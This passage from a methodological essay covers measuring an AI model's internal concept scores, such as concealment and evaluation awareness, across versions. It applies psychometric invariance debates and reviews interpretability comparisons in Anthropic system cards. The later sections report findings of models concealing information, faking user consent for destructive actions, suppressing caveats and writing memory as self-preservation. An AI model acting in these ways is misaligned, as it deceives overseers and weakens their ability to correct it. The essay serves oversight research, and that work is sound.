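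In an invented example, every loading is 1, and the average scores of the four concealment concepts change by −0.20, −0.10, +0.02 and +0.04.

| Rule | Estimated change in concealment |
|---|---|
| Average all four concepts | −0.06 |
| Take the median | −0.04 |
| Use the last two concepts as anchors | +0.03 |

Even the direction depends on the rule. Averaging makes sense if the concepts' own shifts scatter evenly around zero, and anchoring does if some concepts have barely shifted and the analyst knows which. Partial invariance and alignment assume that most items are nearly unchanged, but Robitzsch and Lüdtke doubt that this is common. In their experience with cognitive tests, the shifts usually look more like a normal distribution. With fewer than about 20 items, the data are unlikely to show which pattern holds.

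They also object to partial invariance when there are more than two groups, because a comparison of Poland with Germany may depend on different items from a comparison of Poland with Austria. Sterner, who otherwise defends invariance, agrees. An overseer comparing a series of versions could have the same problem if the change from A to B depends on "withholding information" and the change from B to C depends on "covering tracks".

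However, Robitzsch and Lüdtke's case against requiring invariance assumes a fixed questionnaire. Full invariance ensures the same result with any subset of the items, which they consider irrelevant if everyone uses the whole scale. Regeneration replaces the items, so an overseer needs a result that doesn't depend on which items are in the list. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also accept that researchers must make sure the items are equivalent in substance, for instance by translating them accurately, and deny only that a statistical test can do this. Nobody has done the equivalent of checking the translation for a newly trained dictionary.

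Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument is therefore a poor reason to skip invariance tests after regeneration. Sterner describes a 2024 study that found no scalar invariance, cited them, and made its comparisons anyway. Sterner doubts that they meant to allow this, and reads them as asking for additional or different justification.

Their point about definitions does apply to concept scores, and so does their suggestion to treat disagreement between items as a source of uncertainty. Educational researchers call this uncertainty linking error. A simple estimate is the standard deviation of the items' changes divided by the square root of the number of items. For the four changes above, that is 0.112/√4 = 0.056, almost as large as the average fall of 0.06.

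*Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* treats invariance as a prerequisite but notes that tests can fail because of slight violations that don't affect the comparison of interest. An overseer can check whether a violation matters by leaving out one concept at a time. In the example, the average change then ranges from −0.01 to −0.09, so the size of the fall depends heavily on which concepts are in the list.

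### Scales that stop at zero

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argue that invariance tests often fail for purely arithmetical reasons. If half of a country's respondents answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% say yes in another country, the variance there is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which leaves less room for the answer to rise and fall with other answers. The loading can therefore look smaller in the second country even if people in both understand the question the same way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test does not show that people understood the questions differently.

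Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that existing factor models for ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. Welzel and colleagues stand by their claim in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), where they call non-invariance an "arithmetic artifact" of differing averages on closed-ended scales.

SAE scores are mostly zero and can't be negative, so the argument could well apply to them. In the earlier example of a concept that scores zero until concealment reaches 1, raising average concealment from 0 to 1 triples the apparent loading and moves the intercept of the best-fitting line from 0.08 to −0.10. In a vocabulary whose concepts have different thresholds, the metric and scalar tests would probably both fail. But the average score correctly rises, from 0.08 to 0.40, and an overseer who refused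 to compare the versions would miss a real increase.

The size of the increase is less trustworthy. The average score rises by 0.32 when average concealment rises from 0 to 1, but by 0.68 when it rises from 1 to 2. The overseer might report that concealment is accelerating when it is rising steadily.

The argument also needs the concept to have the same threshold in both versions. Suppose instead that average concealment stays at 0 and the new feature's threshold falls from 1 to 0. The average score again rises from 0.08 to 0.40, and the whole distribution of scores is identical to that from the real increase. Every respondent to a questionnaire sees the same lowest and highest answers, but retraining an SAE can move the point at which each feature becomes active. Low averages therefore adequately explain a failed test only if the overseer has separate evidence that the thresholds have stayed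 the same.

A better statistical model helps with part of this. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales*, a teaching page, recommends a Tobit or hurdle model for measures with many genuine zeros, such as how much money people spend. A Tobit model assumes an underlying score that can fall below zero and treats every observed zero as an underlying score of zero or less. A hurdle model separately estimates whether a score is above zero and, if so, how large it is. A Tobit model could remove the false change in loadings in the first example, but it couldn't distinguish that example from the one with the lower threshold, because the scores are the same. It also needs enough non-zero scores, and a concept that is active on one input in a thousand has only about ten in a set of 10,000.

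### Judging scores by what they predict

Welzel also objects to judging a measure by its "internal coherence", or how its items relate to each other. He complained in a reply to a critic, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), that scholars who insist on such coherence reject measures with strong "external linkages" to the things they ought to predict.

This position rests on a different view of measurement, in which the items define the construct instead of being caused by it. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, where adding up the units in different drinks gives a sensible total even if people who drink a lot of wine drink little beer. Since the items needn't correlate, a test that relies on their correlations is irrelevant.

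An overseer could treat concealment this way too. Withholding information and covering tracks are both worrying, whether or not a model that does one also tends to do the other. But if the items define the total, changing the items changes what the total means. A survey that stopped asking about spirits would record a fall in drinking even if everyone drank as much as before. On this view, the overseer doesn't need to test whether the concepts correlate, but the list of concepts has to stay the same, which is unlikely when the vocabulary is regenerated.

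Meuleman and colleagues argue that Welzel and colleagues gave too little theoretical reason for treating values as this kind of total. They also argue that checking a measure against related variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. Sterner illustrates the problem with a survey question about happiness. If the answers correlate more strongly with health in one country than in another, researchers can't conclude that happiness and health are more closely related there unless they know that the question measures happiness equally well in both. Without knowing that, they also can't conclude from equal correlations that the relationship is equally close in both countries.

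Correlations are even less help in comparing averages because, as in the essay-marking study, a constant shift in the scores doesn't change the correlation. External evidence is more useful when it shows the actual level of the construct. An overseer can get such evidence more easily than survey researchers can, because reviewers who know the facts of a case can often tell whether a response conceals something, while nobody can look up how trusting a respondent is. Welzel's emphasis on external evidence is sound for concept scores if the overseer uses that evidence to calibrate the scores as well as to check that they correlate with it.

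### What averaging removes

Invariance tests use individual answers, but country comparisons use averages over many people. Welzel and colleagues expect most of the errors to cancel out in the averages. Bratt tested this on European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries from 2002 to 2024. The survey measured social trust and political trust with three questions each, on a scale from 0 to 10.

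Bratt compared each country's plain average with a factor score from the alignment method, which allows for measurement error and for items that work differently in different countries. Scalar invariance failed across countries, but the two measures correlated at 0.994 to 0.999 for social trust and 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust, depending on the survey round. Even a single question correlated with the factor scores at about 0.96 or higher.

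An overseer should be cautious about relying on these figures, because countries differ a great deal in trust, while successive model versions may differ only slightly in concealment. Suppose countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and differences in how the questions work add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plain averages then correlate with the true ones at 0.995. If one country's true average varies over time with a standard deviation of only 0.1, errors of the same size reduce the correlation to 0.71.

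Bratt's comparisons over time within single countries are closer to the overseer's situation. Most of the correlations were still above 0.98, but the correlation for political trust was 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium. Bratt concludes that averages can be good enough for describing groups, but that researchers have to check this for each dataset.

The plain averages also looked too precise. For political trust in the latest round, the overlap between countries' 95% confidence intervals was 5.5% with plain averages and 10.1% with factor scores. Recalculating the intervals by resampling the respondents made almost no difference.

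Averaging can only remove errors that are independent of each other. As Bratt points out, systematic errors do not cancel. Running more inputs makes an overseer's average more precise but does not correct a changed intercept. Adding more concepts helps if their intercepts shift independently. If each shift has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average shift has a standard deviation of 0.05 for four concepts and 0.01 for a hundred. If the shifts correlate at 0.3, those standard deviations are 0.069 and 0.055, and adding more concepts cannot reduce the standard deviation below 0.10 × √0.3, or about 0.055.

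Correlated shifts are likely after regeneration, because a stronger activity penalty or a more lenient judge can lower every concealment score at once. The linking error would not reveal this, because a shift shared by all the concepts creates no differences between them. The appeal to averaging is probably the least safe of the objections to invariance testing to apply to regenerated vocabularies.

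### Why passing the tests is not enough either

In *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, Raykov (2024) replied to Robitzsch and Lüdtke that even full invariance does not guarantee that groups' constructs are comparable. The tests measure numerical relationships between items, and two different constructs could produce the same relationships. Raykov suggested that researchers who compare cultures may need linguists or anthropologists to establish that the items mean the same thing in each culture.

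Bratt found an example from the pandemic, when nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give less socially desirable answers when no interviewer is present. Countries that kept their interviewers had no such drop. The alignment method did not indicate a problem in round ten, when it flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust among the 23 countries in all three rounds, compared with 7.6% in round nine and 11.4% in round eleven.

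Other experiments had more encouraging results. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) describes one in which some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others answered the same kind of questions about "gavagai", a nonsense word. The tests clearly rejected invariance, as they should have. They also rejected it in two experiments where some participants learned the rules behind a type of visual puzzle and then did better on those puzzles than their general intelligence would predict.

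*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* replicated an earlier finding that people's answers to questions like the gavagai ones are highly structured and consistent, which researchers usually take as a sign of a good measure. A set of concealment features could likewise be consistent within each version without measuring concealment in either.

The experiments and the survey are compatible if invariance tests mainly detect changes in some items relative to others. Teaching people the puzzle rules raised their puzzle scores but not their scores on the rest of the intelligence test. Removing the interviewer probably lowered the answers to all the trust questions together, much like a shift in every intercept. Regeneration can easily cause such a shift, so Raykov's objection is at least as serious for concept vocabularies as for questionnaires.

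Bratt could see the effect of removing the interviewer only because some countries kept theirs and the survey returned to interviews in the next round. Researchers can't rerun an earlier round with respondents filling in the questionnaire themselves. But an overseer who has kept version A can rerun it with the new vocabulary, as in the crossed design, and measure a shared shift on that version directly.

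## Which oversight conclusions the evidence supports

An overseer can fairly easily find out whether version B conceals more in audits than in conversation, because the same vocabulary is used to score both kinds of task. Finding out whether version B conceals less than version A takes much more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A concept is new or gone | It recurs across several dictionaries for one version, appears in none for the other, and can't be predicted from the other version's raw activations |
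| One concept matters more than another | How much the model's answers change when the overseer removes or suppresses each concept, compared with a control |
| A construct's level rose or fell | Texts at known levels, or equal loadings and intercepts for at least two concepts plus evidence against a shared shift; and a change larger than regeneration alone produces |
| A score crossed a fixed limit | The same as for a change in level, with the limit converted to the new scale; for flags on single responses, equal noise too |
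| One transcript is worse than another | Within a version, a reliable score; between versions, each version's average and reliability as well |
| Nothing changed | The same as for a change in level, plus an equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand |

A concept can look new because the developer searched harder. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports running probes (classifiers or directions that detect a concept in a model's activations) on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, a much more comprehensive search than for previous models. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing it, while a million transcripts should contain about 100 cases. To show that the behaviour is new, the developer would need to search the old version equally thoroughly.

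Scores can't show which of two concepts matters more, because each feature has its own scale, but interventions can help. Anthropic suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and found modest increases in several kinds of misaligned behaviour. To check whether any disturbance to the activations would have the same effect, it also suppressed five directions derived from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. An overseer could rank two concepts by applying pushes of equal size, but this measures their potential influence, and a concept with a strong effect may rarely be active. Deleting each concept where it naturally occurs better measures how much the model uses it.

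Fixed limits need converting from one version to the other. In the earlier calibration example, texts with no concealment scored 0.06 in both versions, while texts with blatant concealment scored 0.66 in version A and 0.46 in version B. A limit halfway between the two levels would be 0.36 for version A but 0.26 for version B. A model averaging 0.30 in version B would therefore appear to be within the limit if the version A figure were still used, even though it had exceeded the equivalent limit for version B.

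### Showing that nothing changed

An overseer who finds no significant difference in concealment can't conclude from the test that nothing has changed. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true change were zero. With few or noisy data, almost no result would be surprising, so the test can miss a real change.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change is large enough to matter. The overseer chooses a margin *M* and tests two hypotheses, that the change is −*M* or lower and that it is +*M* or higher. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the change lies within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to fit between −*M* and +*M*.

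Here are two invented comparisons with a margin of 0.02:

| | Few inputs | Many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −0.030 | −0.004 |
| Standard error | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Significantly different from zero | No | Yes |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.063 to 0.003 | −0.006 to −0.002 |
| Within the margin | No | Yes |

The first comparison is compatible with no change, but also with a fall three times as large as the margin. The second shows a real change that is too small to matter. An overseer who looked only at statistical significance would wrongly dismiss the first result and act on the second.

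The margin should come from the decision the score informs. If a developer would delay a release over a rise in concealment of 0.03 but not over one of 0.02, a margin of 0.02 is reasonable. The overseer has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, since afterwards they could easily pick one just wide enough to include the result. The margin should also be stated in terms of concealment rather than the raw score, because with a loading of 0.4, a rise of 0.02 in the score means a rise of 0.05 in concealment.

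For the test to pass 80% of the time when nothing has changed, the standard error must be no more than about a third of the margin, or 0.0068 here. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, this takes about 1,700 independent responses from each version. If the prompts come in families of 20 similar ones whose scores correlate at 0.3, it takes about 11,500 responses from each version.

Running more inputs does not reduce the scatter from regeneration. In the earlier example with five dictionaries per version, the difference between the two averages had a standard deviation of 0.017, which is too large to establish equivalence within 0.02. The overseer would need about 32 dictionaries per version, or a wider margin of about 0.05. Scoring both versions with every dictionary should help, because a dictionary that gives one version high scores will tend to do the same for the other, and that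 part of the scatter cancels in the difference.

Large samples create the opposite problem, because a significance test can then reject equality over a trivial difference. Suppose a new vocabulary raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.305. With 1,000 independent responses per version, the difference is about 0.6 standard errors, and a test would probably miss it. With 50,000, the same difference is about 4 standard errors, and a test would reject equality.

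The chi-square tests for loadings and intercepts have the same weakness, because even a slight misfit raises the statistic by roughly the size of the misfit times the number of responses. With three constraints and a misfit of 0.001, chi-square rises by about 5 for 2,000 responses and 53 for 50,000, while the 5% critical value is 7.8 for both.

Invariance tests therefore need margins too. If the overseer wants the average of four concepts to be accurate to within 0.01, the test should check whether the changes in their intercepts average less than 0.01. Texts at known levels can help estimate this average change. A successful equivalence test covers only the quantity tested. For example, average concealment could stay the same even if concealment rose in coding tasks and fell in conversation.

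### Measures that assume the concepts stay the same

Some researchers have proposed measures that reduce the change between two versions' explanations to a few numbers. The simplest approach is subtraction. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, measure the importance of an input variable by replacing it with a typical value and recording how much the model's output drops. If *φ<sub>j</sub>* is the importance of variable *j*, the change is

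$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \phi^B_j(x) - \phi^A_j(x).$$

They tried this on 45 combinations of dataset and model update, using small classical models such as random forests. The results were sensible where the right answer was known. When an update changed only how a nearest-neighbour classifier searched its data, the ten most important variables were the same before and after on all three datasets. (One dataset has only 13 variables, so any two lists of ten would share at least seven.) Changing the kind of boundary a model could draw produced much larger differences.

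Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, use a distance instead. Their measure for model updates, ERI-M, compares the explanations from successive checkpoints or retraining runs. If Δ is the expected distance between the explanations of an input, the score is

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta},$$

which equals 1 when the explanations are identical.

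Both formulas compare the *j*th number in one explanation with the *j*th number in the other. This works for input variables because they keep their meaning when the model changes, and Hemmat and Fatemi were careful to give both versions the same inputs, preprocessing and typical values. The comparison fails for regenerated concepts, whose order and number can change. If two vocabularies contain the same two concepts in the opposite order, with importances of (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), the explanations are equivalent, but subtraction gives −0.3 and 0.3, and ERI-M with ordinary Euclidean distance falls from 1 to 0.70. If the lists have different lengths, as Oikarinen and colleagues' two ImageNet vocabularies did, neither formula is defined.

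Matching the concepts first would make the formulas usable, but any matching error would count as a change in the model, and concepts without a match would be excluded. ERI-M also depends on the units. Multiplying every importance by 10 lowers it from 0.70 to 0.19 in the example. Sengupta and colleagues also measure what happens when two input variables carry the same information, such as height in inches and in centimetres. This is closer to a change of vocabulary, but the analyst has to know which variables are redundant.

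*Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026) measures changes in the rules that a decision tree applies to each case, again with a fixed set of variables. Suzuki then trains new trees to keep those changes small, so that people who rely on the rules don't have to relearn them. Oversight has a different aim. If version B has become more candid, its explanations should change, and a measure that rewards stability would penalize that improvement.

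An overseer could still use these measures by applying them to the words of an input instead of to concepts. If version A and version B read the same audit report, subtracting A's scores from B's could show whether B's summary depends more on the sentence that mentions an error. This comparison wouldn't depend on a concept vocabulary, though it wouldn't measure concealment.

### An audit in order

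The tests from psychometrics work best in a fixed order, because each one relies on the one before. First the overseer should write down the inputs, the constructs, the criteria for each test and the margins.

1. Regenerate the vocabulary at least twice on version A, using new random seeds. If the score moves by more than the change the overseer wants to detect, the overseer can average over more vocabularies or restrict the claim to larger changes. Two new vocabularies and the original give only a rough idea of the scatter, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With five vocabularies the range is 0.6 to 2.9 times. If the concepts mostly fail to return, testing them on version B is pointless.

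2. Match the concepts in versions A and B by how they behave on texts that both versions read. Drop concepts without a counterpart from the combined score and report them separately. This also narrows the claim. A score that has lost "covering tracks" no longer measures concealment in the original sense, and the overseer should rename it. If fewer than two concepts remain, go straight to linking.

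3. Test the loadings. If one or two concepts fail, let their loadings differ or drop them. If most fail, restrict the claim to comparisons within each version, such as which kind of task has the highest score.

4. Test the intercepts. If they differ but the loadings are equal, the overseer can still compare how steeply concealment rises with task length in the two versions. A claim about its average level has to wait for a successful link.

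5. Find the concepts responsible, using the tests for item bias. Drop a flagged concept only if texts that reviewers have already marked show that it has stopped working, and report the result with and without it.

6. Link the versions with texts at known levels, and score both versions with both vocabularies. This is necessary even if every earlier test passed, because all the concepts may have shifted together. If the old and new scales can't be connected within the margin, rescore the old versions with the new vocabulary and publish the revised figures.

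Rescoring is possible only if the developer has kept the old weights, and it works only if the new vocabulary measures concealment adequately in the old versions. Otherwise the overseer should end the series and start another, because an unbroken line across the change would have no clear meaning. Publishing both vocabularies' scores for one version at the break would at least let readers see how large the jump is.

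Steps 1 and 2 can save a lot of work. Regenerating the vocabulary on version A doesn't require version B, so a developer can do it before version B has finished training. If the score turns out to be too unstable, there is still time to choose different concepts or collect labelled examples.

### What Anthropic's system cards compare

Anthropic has published several comparisons of internal concepts between models, besides the emotion readings in the Mythos Preview card. The most explicit is about evaluation awareness. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is "approximately equally as aware" as Mythos 5 according to probes, but less aware according to its answers to a follow-up question about how likely it is that a transcript was a synthetic test.

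The probes are a good basis for comparing the two models because they are defined the same way for both. Anthropic defines them by three contrasts between prompts, one of which compares an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI having a conversation. It computed the directions from each model's own activations, so they can differ between models.

Anthropic then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a test transcript would score higher than a real one. The AUC depends only on ranking, so the two models' scores don't need the same unit or zero. But it measures how well a probe separates tests from real use, not how aware the model is. If a model became equally more suspicious of tests and real use, its AUC would stay the same. A noisier probe would make a model look less aware. For example, if the scores are normally distributed and the mean scores of the two kinds of transcript differ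 by one standard deviation, the AUC is 0.76, and noise that doubles the variance lowers it to 0.69.

The procedure also differed between the two cards:

| | Mythos 5 card | Sonnet 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts that define the probes | Three | The same three |
| Combining the probes | Standardised against real transcripts, then averaged | Averaged directly |
| Model that ran the test conversations | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
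| Real transcripts for comparison | Internal coding sessions | Internal coding sessions, or the original session where a test was based on one |

Averaging the probes directly gives more weight to whichever varies most. If the probes are uncorrelated and one has five times the standard deviation of each of the other two, it accounts for 93% of the variance of the average. The choice of real transcripts also matters. Anthropic found that the original sessions, which Sonnet 5 hadn't written, scored higher for awareness on the probes than Sonnet 5's own coding sessions, but lower on the follow-up question.

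Anthropic does not say whether it rescored Mythos 5 with the Sonnet 5 procedure. If it didn't, the similar results could come from differences in procedure that happened to cancel out. Anthropic also gives no margin for "approximately equally", which is a claim that nothing changed.

It is unclear what the measures of evaluation awareness capture. Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than prior models that it might be in a test, so its awareness looks similar, lower or higher depending on the measure. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reports only small positive correlations between its measures and suggests that they may capture different kinds of awareness or may be noisy or biased. Either way, an overseer should report each measure under its own name instead of calling them all evaluation awareness. Anthropic's statement that it has no evidence of a "dramatic or discontinuous increase"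 in Mythos 5 is suitably cautious, but it does not rule out a moderate increase.

Other comparisons involve a regenerated list of concepts. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns the activations at one point in a text into a short description in words. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where these descriptions disagreed with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond what its behaviour revealed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In September Anthropic used the same kind of pipeline for Mythos 5.1 and listed ten groups instead of six. Anthropic doesn't publish a matching between the lists, but their names and descriptions suggest this one:

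| Opus 5, July | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|
| Fabrication awareness | Fabrication awareness |
| Task represented as a graded evaluation | Modeling a hidden test or grader |
| Fabricated user consent for destructive actions | Representing user approval that was never given |
| Awareness of destructive / out-of-scope actions | Awareness of wrongdoing (partial match) |
| Awareness of attempted manipulation | No clear match |
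| Memory writing as self-preservation | No clear match |

Six of the September groups have no clear match in July. One is "Suppressing a material caveat", which is close to the overseer's "withholding information". Both lists are selections, and both came from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, mostly from early snapshots of the models, so the lack of a July match doesn't establish that the newer model has started to leave out caveats. Similarly, "Memory writing as self-preservation" might be missing in September only because fewer of the flagged tasks let the model leave notes for later sessions.

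Anthropic calls the September findings consistent with those for prior models. The recurring themes loosely support that, but without counts or a matching between old and new themes, we can't tell whether any behaviour became more or less common. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the NLA, the grouping instructions or the mix of transcripts stayed the same. A fresh list is still reasonable for finding problems in a new model, which is the purpose of the exercise.

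A longer series would also span changes of method. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was its first to include mechanistic interpretability tools. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says Anthropic found that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often as that model's post-training went on. This trend is easier to interpret if Anthropic scored every snapshot with the same dictionary, although the model's activations could still have drifted away from it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features alongside activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs. For Mythos 5, its investigator relied mainly on an NLA.

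Outside reviewers are starting to examine system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. To assess comparisons of internal concepts, reviewers would need to know which of the vocabulary, labels, scoring method and inputs stayed the same, and whether the developer rescored the older model.

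Anthropic could strengthen its comparisons without new methods. It could run the Sonnet 5 procedure on Mythos 5 and publish both results with confidence intervals. It could also have one grader sort the July and September findings into both lists of groups. If the grader found memory writing as self-preservation among the Mythos 5.1 findings, that category's absence from the September list would result from how the findings were grouped.
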